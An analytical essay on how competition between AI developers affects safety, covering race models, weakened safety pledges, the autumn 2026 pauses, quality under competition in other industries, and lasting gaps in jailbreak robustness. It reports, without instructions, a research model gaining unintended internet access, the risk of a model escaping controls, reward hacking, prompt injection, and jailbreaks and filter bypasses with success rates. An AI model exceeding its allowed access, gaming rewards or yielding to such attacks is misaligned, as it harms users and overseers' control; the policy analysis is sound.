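Safety takes time as well as money. A developer that tests a model for three more months gives its rivals three months to release theirs first. If being early is valuable enough, a developer may cut its testing short even though a disaster would hurt it badly.

### How a lead buys caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

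A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

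With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability can have a safety of 0.6. The runner-up can stay close behind in score only by taking fewer precautions, so its safety is 0.3 lower, at 0.3. If the runner-up then improves until the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the runner-up's to 0.1, so the safety gap narrows but both teams become more dangerous.

If each of n teams knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

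| | Safety of a team with capability 1.2 | Safety of a team with capability 0.6 | Range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2 |

More teams and greater enmity both lower safety. They also shrink the difference in safety between the two teams, though not the ratio. But extra teams don't always make a disaster more likely, because only weak teams take risks in this model, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

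Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the opposite, that restraint is harder when firms can't see each other's capabilities. The two firms in its model can change speed at any time, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once. A firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, so the rival gains less by speeding up. If the firm can't see the rival's progress until later, the rival can build a bigger lead before the firm responds.

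In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, both race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader advances some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races the whole time. Only the most capable AI creates risk in this model, so the follower adds none until it catches up. In practice, a less capable model with weak safeguards can still do damage.

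In both models, the leader behaves more cautiously than the follower, and an experiment gives this some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if they won or tied.

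Players made unsafe choices more often when they were behind and after their opponent had made one. The effect of being behind is uncertain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers also looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed. In one of those tests, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players made unsafe choices.

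A laggard may also hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study rival states and find that a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

### Releasing before the tests are done

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms release a model rather than how carefully they build it. They consider two identical firms that can each release now or test for a period first. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters, perhaps because its users' data have improved the model or because switching is inconvenient.

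Suppose a firm with the market to itself would earn $100 million per period from a safe model. An unsafe model would instead cost the firm $450 million in liability, and the firm would then withdraw it. Each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and firms that release together split both profits and liability. Releasing immediately therefore brings an expected profit of $80 million and an expected liability of $90 million in the first period. If tests catch every fault, the firms would earn the most in total by both waiting.

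Going first is an advantage only if both models are safe, because otherwise the firms don't share the market. The chance that both are safe is 64% if the two models' risks are unrelated and 80% if they are identical. If the early firm keeps 65% of the market, the 15 percentage points above an even split are worth $9.6 million in the first case and $12 million in the second.

If only one firm releases early, it bears the whole expected loss of $10 million, but if both do, each bears $5 million. Both therefore release early if the advantage of releasing first is worth more than $10 million, and both wait if it is worth less than $5 million. Between those values, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this range to the fear of missing out.

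| Early firm's share against a late rival | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $3.2 million: both wait | $4 million: both wait |
| 65% | $9.6 million: both wait or both release early | $12 million: both release early |
| 70% | $12.8 million: both release early | $16 million: both release early |

Similar technology thus makes premature release more likely, which is worrying because AI developers build their models in similar ways. But the similarity also lets a firm learn from its rival's mistakes. Suppose the risks are identical, the early firm keeps 55% of the market, and tests catch only half of unsafe models. If both firms wait, each can expect to earn about $6 million over the two periods, so one of them does better by releasing first and earning $34 million. The other then earns $36 million by waiting to see what happens, compared with $35 million if it also releases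 early.

In this case, identical firms behave differently, and the model doesn't determine which of them goes first. In the model's other cases, the firms behave alike, so competition changes how cautious they are but doesn't create differences between them.

Firms also sometimes wait to learn from a rival even though they would earn more in total if both released early. In these cases, only one firm releases early, or neither does. The public may benefit from this delay. If a disaster would do enough damage and both periods matter equally, society does best when neither firm releases early.

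Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models as one way to reduce the advantage of going first. But they assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model before it does more harm, which isn't possible with open-weight models. They also leave out spending on safety, and they acknowledge that real developers differ in how they approach it.

### More firms, more resources and better safety research

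In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

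Giving every firm more resources also brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources also make AGI safer, but above a critical number of firms they make it more dangerous. Above that number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, yet they keep racing. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. These results concern the speed and risk of the industry as a whole, and therefore its overall level of safety.

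*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete for a prize through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. They all choose the same amount of the activity, even if some want the prize much more than others, so the spread between them disappears. The most reckless player alone determines which amounts are stable. In this model, adding players makes everyone less reckless, the reverse of the 2026 result, so the case for fewer AI developers depends on which model is closer to the truth.

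Better safety research may help less than hoped, because firms can use it to take more risks. Robert Trager and four colleagues modelled this trade-off between safety and performance, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned their model into a web app. Suppose a new technique halves the risk of an AI system at any given level of performance. A firm that previously accepted a 2% risk could lower it to 1%, or it could give its system more freedom to act until the risk is back at 2%. Competition pushes the firm towards the second choice.

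A careless firm may already be close to the best performance anyone can achieve, so it has little to gain by trading added safety for more performance. If a safety technique cuts its risk from 10% to 5% while a careful firm's risk stays at 2%, the gap between them narrows from 8 percentage points to 3. Small safety advances may therefore help the least safe firms most, provided those firms adopt them.

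### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer that keeps a promise to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous loses time in the race. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some had made theirs depend on what competitors do.

The companies argue that stopping on their own would achieve little if a less careful rival carried on. Anthropic wrote in a 2024 version of its safety policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was already creating a serious risk, because it would then add little to the danger. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival.

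Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's reviewers accused the four companies of "moving the goalposts". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems even if they are demonstrably unsafe. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, which it weakened in the third version of its policy.

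The disagreement is partly about how rivals would respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that they slow only part of the way, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. In Gan's main example, three racing developers get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule stretches that stage to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the race for commercial leadership, averaging two ways of calculating that share. The share is 44% if the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25%. The rest of the difference arises because each developer bears only part of the danger it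 adds.

If developers match a careless rival, the most reckless developer sets the level of safety for all of them, as in Polborn's model. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would preserve some of the difference between them, but OpenAI's own safety could still fall along with its rival's. Conditional promises can also raise safety, if developers agree to slow down when their rivals do.

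### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back their most advanced work in autumn 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

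A developer interested only in being first would not have accepted these pauses, but they may not have slowed either company much. OpenAI's lasted 11 days, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's pause on releases is stronger evidence against a pure race, because it delays the products that customers pay for.

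OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that paused, are among the leaders, which fits the theory that leaders can pause with the least risk of falling behind. But they are close rivals, and Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution when the leader has only a small lead. OpenAI's pause is easier to explain, because an AI model that escapes its controls threatens the company that built it.

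In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Both sides may be partly right. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita notes that companies can sincerely want rules for everyone because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

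The companies have not yet agreed on such a rule. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and argues that it won't slow the race because each developer still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could still narrow differences in safety practices if they make careless signatories improve.

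Without a common limit, a developer that pauses alone risks losing the lead that allowed it to be cautious. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with e = 0.5, the highest safety level a leader can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.4 if its advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 during a pause. A short pause can still be worthwhile if it produces lasting safety improvements that don't slow the developer down later.

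## What competition did to hidden quality in other industries

Economists have measured how competition affected hard-to-see quality in car inspection, hospitals, software, electricity and air travel. Competition lowered quality in some of these industries and left it unchanged or raised it in others. Much of the difference comes from whether buyers want the quality and can see it, whether prices are free to fall, and whether a regulator enforces a minimum.

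### When customers want a lenient inspector

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do the testing. Drivers want their cars to pass, while the harm from a dirty car falls mostly on other people who breathe the exhaust. A garage that fails a car is therefore in much the same position as an AI developer whose model refuses a request, because leniency would please the customer but put other people at risk.

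*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a 0.089 percentage point higher pass rate, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. That is about one extra pass for every 80 cars that fail. The first rival seems to have mattered about three times as much, and pass rates kept rising up to about the fifth or sixth rival.

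Garages had good reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth more than $2,000 a year.

The effect of competition depended on how readily customers would switch garages, as well as on the number of firms. Owners of luxury cars switch less often, and extra rivals made no significant difference to their cars' pass rates.

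The harm from competition also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase the fault data in a car's computer, but some of the computer's self-checks then stay incomplete until someone drives the car for a while. The test allowed two incomplete checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, but only one in newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.254 points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. The slightly stricter test seems to have removed nearly all the harm from competition, even though mechanics knew other ways to cheat.

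Bennett and colleagues caution that their results don't definitively establish cause, because garages choose where to open. One of their own checks supports this caution. Some garages test only their owner's fleet, such as police cars, and don't compete for customers, so nearby garages should not affect their pass rates. But their pass rates were about 0.8 points lower for each garage nearby. Crowded locations probably differ in ways the analysis misses, although a bias in this direction would hide some of the effect of competition on ordinary garages.

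Each nearby rival raised the pass rate at new garages about four times as much as at established ones. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the "race to the bottom". But a newcomer with no rivals had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than an established garage. On these estimates, newcomers became more lenient than established garages only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and the average garage had 1.6. Newness is not a reliable guide to an AI developer's safety either, since Anthropic and xAI differ in their approaches to safety and both started after OpenAI and Google.

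Most studies of competition and quality report only averages, but this one also compares the whole range of garages. Of the garages with no rival nearby, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 9.1% of garages with at least one rival nearby. The share in the most lenient tenth was 9.6% without rivals and 10.4% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Competition seems to have made strict garages rarer without creating many extremely lenient ones, which is a small step towards low pooling.

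Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and made the cars run differently during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' actual emissions with the competition their makers faced, measured by the maker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. There was more cheating where competition was stronger. Carmakers, unlike New York's garages, set their own prices, so competition can encourage this kind of misconduct even when prices aren't fixed.

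### Hospital records

Patients want hospitals to keep their records private, but they can hardly judge how well a hospital does it. *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (Gaynor, Hydari and Telang, 2012) compared about 200 reported data breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011 across 380 urban areas. It measured competition with a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a single hospital, 2,500 for four equal hospitals and 2,000 for five.

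A 100-point rise in the concentration index was associated with 5% fewer breaches, so going from five equal-sized hospitals to four would be associated with roughly a quarter fewer. The researchers suggest that hospitals with more rivals move money from data protection to things that patients notice. As support, they find that hospitals in less concentrated areas were more likely to have costly marks of quality, such as training programmes for doctors.

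This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study counts breaches per area, and an area with more hospitals has more places where a breach can happen. If every hospital had the same risk, going from five hospitals to four would by itself cut breaches by 20%, which is most of the estimated effect. The study adjusts for population and total beds, but not for the number of hospitals. Larger hospitals have more breaches, so the distortion is probably smaller than 20%.

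When Gaynor and colleagues looked at individual hospitals instead, those in more competitive areas still had more breaches, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for other characteristics. The study compared different places over the same period, not the same place before and after a change in competition. It did not examine whether competition made hospitals' data protection more or less alike.

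### One health service under two pricing rules

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice, with different rules on price. In the 1990s, hospitals bargained over prices with the public bodies that paid for care, and outsiders had few ways to judge quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage's *Competition and quality* (2008) measured quality by deaths among heart attack patients. An earlier version, from 2003, based its measures of competition on the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive and also used changes in government policy, which promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997.

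Heart attack deaths fell more slowly at hospitals that faced more competition, while waiting times improved. Propper and colleagues conclude that these hospitals let unmeasured quality slip. Buyers could easily see prices and waiting lists, but not death rates.

In 2006 the government tried again, requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of at least four hospitals while it phased in a fixed payment for each patient treated. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals that had many rivals before the reform with those that had few. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), they found that heart attack survival after the reform was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. They detected no rise in spending. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues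 also studied the reform in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2010). In the version published in 2011, they found that heart attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas after the reform.

Quality suffered when hospitals could compete on price and improved when they couldn't, but prices were not the only change. From 2007, a public website gave patients information about hospitals, and patients started to move towards those with better survival and shorter waits. Family doctors could also advise them, since a practice sends about six patients a year for hip replacements and can learn which hospitals do them well. A company's security team could give similar help to employees who use AI.

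Later findings are more mixed. People having a heart attack go where the ambulance takes them, so hospitals don't compete for them directly. Their survival is a good measure of competition's effect only if hospitals that improve planned care also improve emergency care. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed emergency patients until 2011 and accounted for different types of heart attack and stroke. They found no significant effect of the reform on deaths from either. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true fall could be almost zero.

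For planned operations, where patients do choose, competition may even have lowered quality. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, measured the share of patients readmitted as emergencies within 28 days. The reform raised this rate after hip replacements by 0.57 percentage points, from a base of 5.72%, at a hospital with an average number of rivals compared with one that had none. The equivalent rise after knee replacements was 0.30 points, from a base of 1.9%. The reform had no effect on readmissions after heart bypass operations.

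The researchers think the fixed price was too low. Suppose the government pays £6,000 for an operation and improving quality would attract 100 more patients. If each operation costs the hospital £5,000, the extra patients bring in £100,000 towards the cost of the improvement. If each costs £7,000, the hospital loses £100,000 on them. When patients can switch more easily, more of them respond to quality, which strengthens the hospital's incentive to improve in the first case and to let quality slip in the second. By the researchers' rough calculations, hospitals lost more on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses.

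The evidence on bypasses is disputed. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, report that the reform saved bypass patients' lives. When the government proposed extending hospital competition, Bevan and Skellern reviewed the research and questioned whether it supported the plan. Fixed prices seem able to turn competition towards quality, but only if the price makes customers worth attracting.

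These studies mostly measure how rivals affect a hospital's average quality, not whether hospitals become more alike. Gravelle, Santos and Siciliani address the second question more directly by testing whether English hospitals had higher quality when their rivals did. In 2009–10, a hospital's quality was positively linked to its rivals' on seven of 16 measures and significantly negatively linked on none. On those seven, a 10% improvement by rivals was associated with an improvement of less than 3%, so a hospital that was behind would have closed only a little of the gap. Neighbouring hospitals may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to competition, such as the health of local people.

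### Software patches

Competition seems to have improved one hidden quality of software, which is how quickly companies fix security flaws. The same flaw often affects several companies' products, for instance because they share code. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), Ashish Arora, Chris Forman, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang compared how long companies took to release a fix when more or fewer other companies shared the flaw.

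Companies fixed a flaw sooner when more of their direct rivals had it too, and also when companies in other markets shared it. A plausible reason is that the first company to publish a fix draws attention to the flaw. Attackers and the other companies' customers then know that those customers are exposed.

A flaw that affects many companies may also be more serious or better publicised, which would speed up repairs even without competition. The study also measures how quickly companies repaired known flaws, not how many flaws their products had at release. Competition could speed up repairs while also leading companies to rush out products with more flaws.

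The best parallel in AI is indirect prompt injection, because the victim is usually the customer. If one developer announces a defence, its rivals' customers have a selfish reason to ask for one too. A developer faces less pressure to fix a universal jailbreak, which mostly harms people other than its customers, even when a public test shows that rivals already defend against it.

### Nuclear plants and airlines

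Electricity customers can't tell how safely a reactor runs, and the power reaching their homes is the same either way. When American states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices meant to cover their costs. The new owners had to make their money by selling power at market prices, and critics feared they would neglect safety.

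Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the safety of reactors that utilities sold, before and after the sale, with that of reactors they kept. The measures included fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious rule violations and unplanned events that could lead to an accident. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

An owner that sells at market prices loses revenue whenever a reactor is shut down, so it has a financial reason to prevent faults. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept inspecting every plant and could order one to close. Hausman's results can't fully separate these influences, or separate the effect of competition from that of new managers. They also provide little evidence about meltdowns, which are too rare for a statistical comparison. An owner might prevent the small faults that cost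 it money and still do too little to prevent a disaster whose victims would mostly be other people.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines later had more accidents and other safety incidents. The link was strongest among the smaller of these airlines. This fits the theory of reputation, in which a firm with less future profit to lose has less reason to be careful. But bad management may also explain both the low profits and the poor safety.

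Rose's finding also suggests that competition would widen the safety gap between weak and strong airlines if it reduced the weak ones' profits more. This is an inference, because the study measured profit, not competition.

In 1978 Congress freed American airlines to choose their fares and routes, which made competition much tougher. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1992), a later review, found that accident rates nevertheless continued their long decline. The Federal Aviation Administration still licensed pilots, approved aircraft and policed maintenance, so airlines competing on fares could not legally let safety fall below its minimum. Aircraft and navigation also improved over these years. Tough price competition therefore did not stop safety from improving under a strong regulator, though accidents might have fallen faster without that competition.

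### Which conditions AI meets

The table sorts the cases by the four conditions. Some of the entries are matters of judgement, particularly how well buyers could see quality.

| | Do buyers want the quality? | Can they see it? | Can the price fall? | Is there an enforced minimum? | What happened to average quality | Evidence on the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | No, most want leniency | Yes, the car passes or fails | No | Weakly enforced | Fell with more rivals | Strict garages became rarer |
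| Carmakers' emissions | Few do | No | Yes | Yes, but firms evaded it | More cheating with tougher competition | None |
| Hospital records | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Weak | Probably fell, on thin evidence | None |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Yes | Waiting times, but not death rates | Yes | Public oversight | Improved more slowly with more rivals | None |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Yes | Partly | No | Public oversight | Rose in early studies, mixed in later ones | Hospitals partly followed their rivals |
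| Software patches | Yes | Once the flaw is public | Yes | No | Faster repairs with more rivals | None |
| Nuclear plants | Most don't consider it | No | Yes | Strong | Unchanged or better after the sales | None |
| Airlines | Yes | Seldom | Yes, since 1978 | Strong | Kept improving after deregulation | Less profitable airlines had more accidents |

In these eight cases, the clearest failures came where buyers didn't want the quality and firms could get around the minimum standard. Where buyers wanted it, the result depended more on what they could see and how firms set prices. With a strong regulator, quality held up even though buyers could see little of it and prices were free to fall. Eight cases can't prove a rule, especially when the studies use such different methods.

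On the first two conditions, jailbreak robustness resembles the emissions tests, because most customers gain little from it but do notice refusals. The match is imperfect, because a driver whose car would fail an honest test wants the inspector to break the rules, while most people who complain about refusals have asked for something harmless. A better filter can satisfy them without helping an attacker.

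Preventing reward hacking and protecting customers' data are more like hospital care or software security. Customers want both, so better information could lead competition to improve them, much as hygiene grades did for restaurants. For now customers see little of either, so firms may neglect both while competing on things customers notice, as happened with hospitals.

AI pricing falls between the two English systems because developers are free to cut prices but, at least for closed models, seldom do. This favors only the kinds of quality that customers want and can see. In New York, fixed prices left garages to compete on leniency, and an AI developer that doesn't want to cut its price could likewise compete by refusing fewer requests. As in the hip replacement case, a developer that loses money on heavy users of a flat-rate subscription gains little from attracting more of them with a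 safer model.

AI is furthest from aviation and nuclear power on the last condition. The European and Californian laws set no minimum score for robustness, and no agency inspects AI models as closely as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors. A reactor's owner can expect a shutdown after any serious fault. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 resembled such a shutdown, but the government has not treated models with weaker safeguards the same way.

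The results for New York's newer cars suggest that even a simple minimum standard can help. The test for those cars was harder to cheat on, and competition from nearby garages made almost no difference to the results, even though the state had not reduced the number of garages or changed what drivers wanted. An AI regulator would have a harder job because attackers keep inventing new methods, and a developer that knows the test can prepare for it, as Volkswagen did.

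## Whether the gap between developers lasts

Developers with weak safeguards may be behind because catching up wouldn't be profitable, or because they haven't finished catching up. A single round of tests can't show which explanation is right, because the scores would be the same either way.

### Three readings of the same gap

Let F be the amount a lagging developer would have to spend today to match the safest developers, and let G be the extra profit it would then earn if its rivals' safety stayed the same. Refusals that annoy customers and filters that use computing power both reduce G.

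- In a lasting split, G is less than F for every laggard. None would gain by catching up, even at today's cost of safeguards, so none does.
- In a transition, G is more than F but the laggards are late. They converge with the leaders as defences spread.
- With a renewed bottom, each developer improves with age, but new ones keep arriving with weak safeguards. The gap is permanent while its members change.

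Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test, and Alder's score never changes. In a transition or with a renewed bottom, every developer behind Alder closes half its remaining gap each year. With a renewed bottom, Dogwood also enters after one year and Elm after two, each with a score of 30. The table shows the scores after two years.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm | Range, all | Range, first three |
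|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 60 | 30 | | | 60 | 60 |
| Lasting split | 90 | 60 | 30 | | | 60 | 60 |
| Transition | 90 | 82.5 | 75 | | | 15 | 15 |
| Renewed bottom | 90 | 82.5 | 75 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 15 |

A renewed bottom has the same overall range as a lasting split, so we have to follow the same companies to tell them apart.

Leaders also keep improving, which makes a transition harder to recognise. If each year Alder gains 10 points and Cedar still closes half the remaining gap, the gap goes from 60 points to 40, 30 and 25, and eventually settles at 20, although Cedar gets safer every year. It helps to measure Cedar's delay in years, because here it settles at two, whereas in a lasting split it would keep growing.

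| | Lasting split | Transition | Renewed bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over time | Stays the same or widens | Shrinks once the leaders slow down | Stays wide overall, shrinks among older firms |
| Changes of rank | Rare, with the same firms last | More common as scores converge | Frequent at the bottom, as firms climb with age |
| Cheaper defences | No effect until F falls below G, then a sudden jump | Laggards catch up faster | Older firms catch up faster, and newcomers may start higher |
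| A public incident | The firm fixes that fault and little else, unless customers or regulators change | Speeds up repairs that were already coming | Weak firms improve or leave, and others replace them |

In the earlier example of two developers with hidden quality, the laggard invests only once the cost falls below 0.206, so a fall from 0.25 to 0.21 would not lead it to invest. The laggard might turn down even free safeguards if matching the leader would start a price war.

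### What has happened since 2024

The grades for company practice are the longest record of the gap. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), six companies averaged 1.25 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.50. By July 2026, the same six averaged 1.63, with a standard deviation of 0.74. The spread rose along with the average, which is evidence that the gap is not just transitional. However, about three-quarters of the increase in spread came between the first and second editions, so changes in how the institute graded companies may explain much of it.

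The average gap in grades between the top three companies and Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek narrowed from 1.35 in summer 2025 to 1.25 in December 2025, then widened to 1.49 by July 2026. Cumming described a "clear and growing divide" between the top three and the stragglers in December, even though the gap had narrowed since the summer.

The range of scores widened partly because the index added companies. Between the first edition and July 2026, it grew from 1.48 to 2.33 across all graded companies, but only to 2.01 among the original six. This is weak evidence that new entrants to the market keep renewing the bottom of the range, because a company can be new to the index without being new to the market. Mistral, which came last, was founded in 2023, the same year as xAI.

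Anthropic came first in all four editions of the index. Among the original six companies, Meta rose from last to fourth, while xAI fell from fifth to last. Meta's rise fits a transition in which companies simply improve with age, but xAI's fall doesn't, since xAI had been in the index from the start.

Capability has converged more clearly than safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between top models was shrinking and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a computer security company, reported in July that flagship models' average performance ranged from about 38% to 53%, while their security scores ranged from 16 to 93. The lowest score is doubtful, because F5 Labs gave the same model, Grok 4.3, a score of 70 in August. But the August scores still ranged from 45 for Grok 4.5 to 98 for Claude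 Fable 5.

A developer that can nearly match its rivals' capability probably has the engineers to match their safeguards too, if it chooses to assign them. A more capable model isn't automatically harder to break. Xander Davies, who attacks models for the UK AI Security Institute, compared two models released six months apart (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). His team broke the first in about 10 minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in effort at about fortyfold. Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment, such as separate filters and extra training, and finds only a weak link between robustness and general ability.

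Google's record looks most like a transition to stronger safeguards. In December 2025, F5 Labs' *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails* scored Gemini 3 at around 50, up from the low 40s for earlier versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing hazardous biology questions more often after its release, and Gemini 4 came within a few percentage points of OpenAI's models on Gray Swan's weapons tests. But FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that over about six months, GPT and Claude models became less willing to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini became more willing.

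### Why a known fix goes unused

Other developers already defend against every kind of attack that worked in FAR.AI's test. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers who are behind catch up by combining several defences, including filters on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning before it replies, and probes that look for warning signs in its internal activity.

A public defence can still be expensive to run, and free filters may be much weaker than the ones leading developers use. F5 Labs describes an attack that uses a false moral rule to get a model to approve of something harmful. The attack got past ShieldGemma-9B, a free filter from Google, 96.3% of the time. Another filter let through only 16.6%, but it did so by marking 69.3% of the samples as needing caution.

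In *What Do Managers Do?*, Gibbons and Henderson (2012) consider four reasons why a firm might not adopt a practice that works for its competitors. Its managers may not know they are behind, may not know what to do about it, may have no incentive to do it, or may try and fail. Of these, only a missing incentive implies a lasting gap between firms.

In ordinary business, managers often don't know that they are behind. In a survey described in BusinessDay, managers' ratings of how well run their firms were did not correlate with the measured quality of management. The developers in FAR.AI's test have little excuse for not knowing how they did, because FAR.AI sent frontier companies an unredacted copy of its results before publication.

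DeepSeek's record suggests that it has weak incentives to improve safety. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that a published jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. DeepSeek could have tested the new model against the published jailbreak before releasing it. It may have tried to fix the fault and failed, but the result doesn't suggest much effort.

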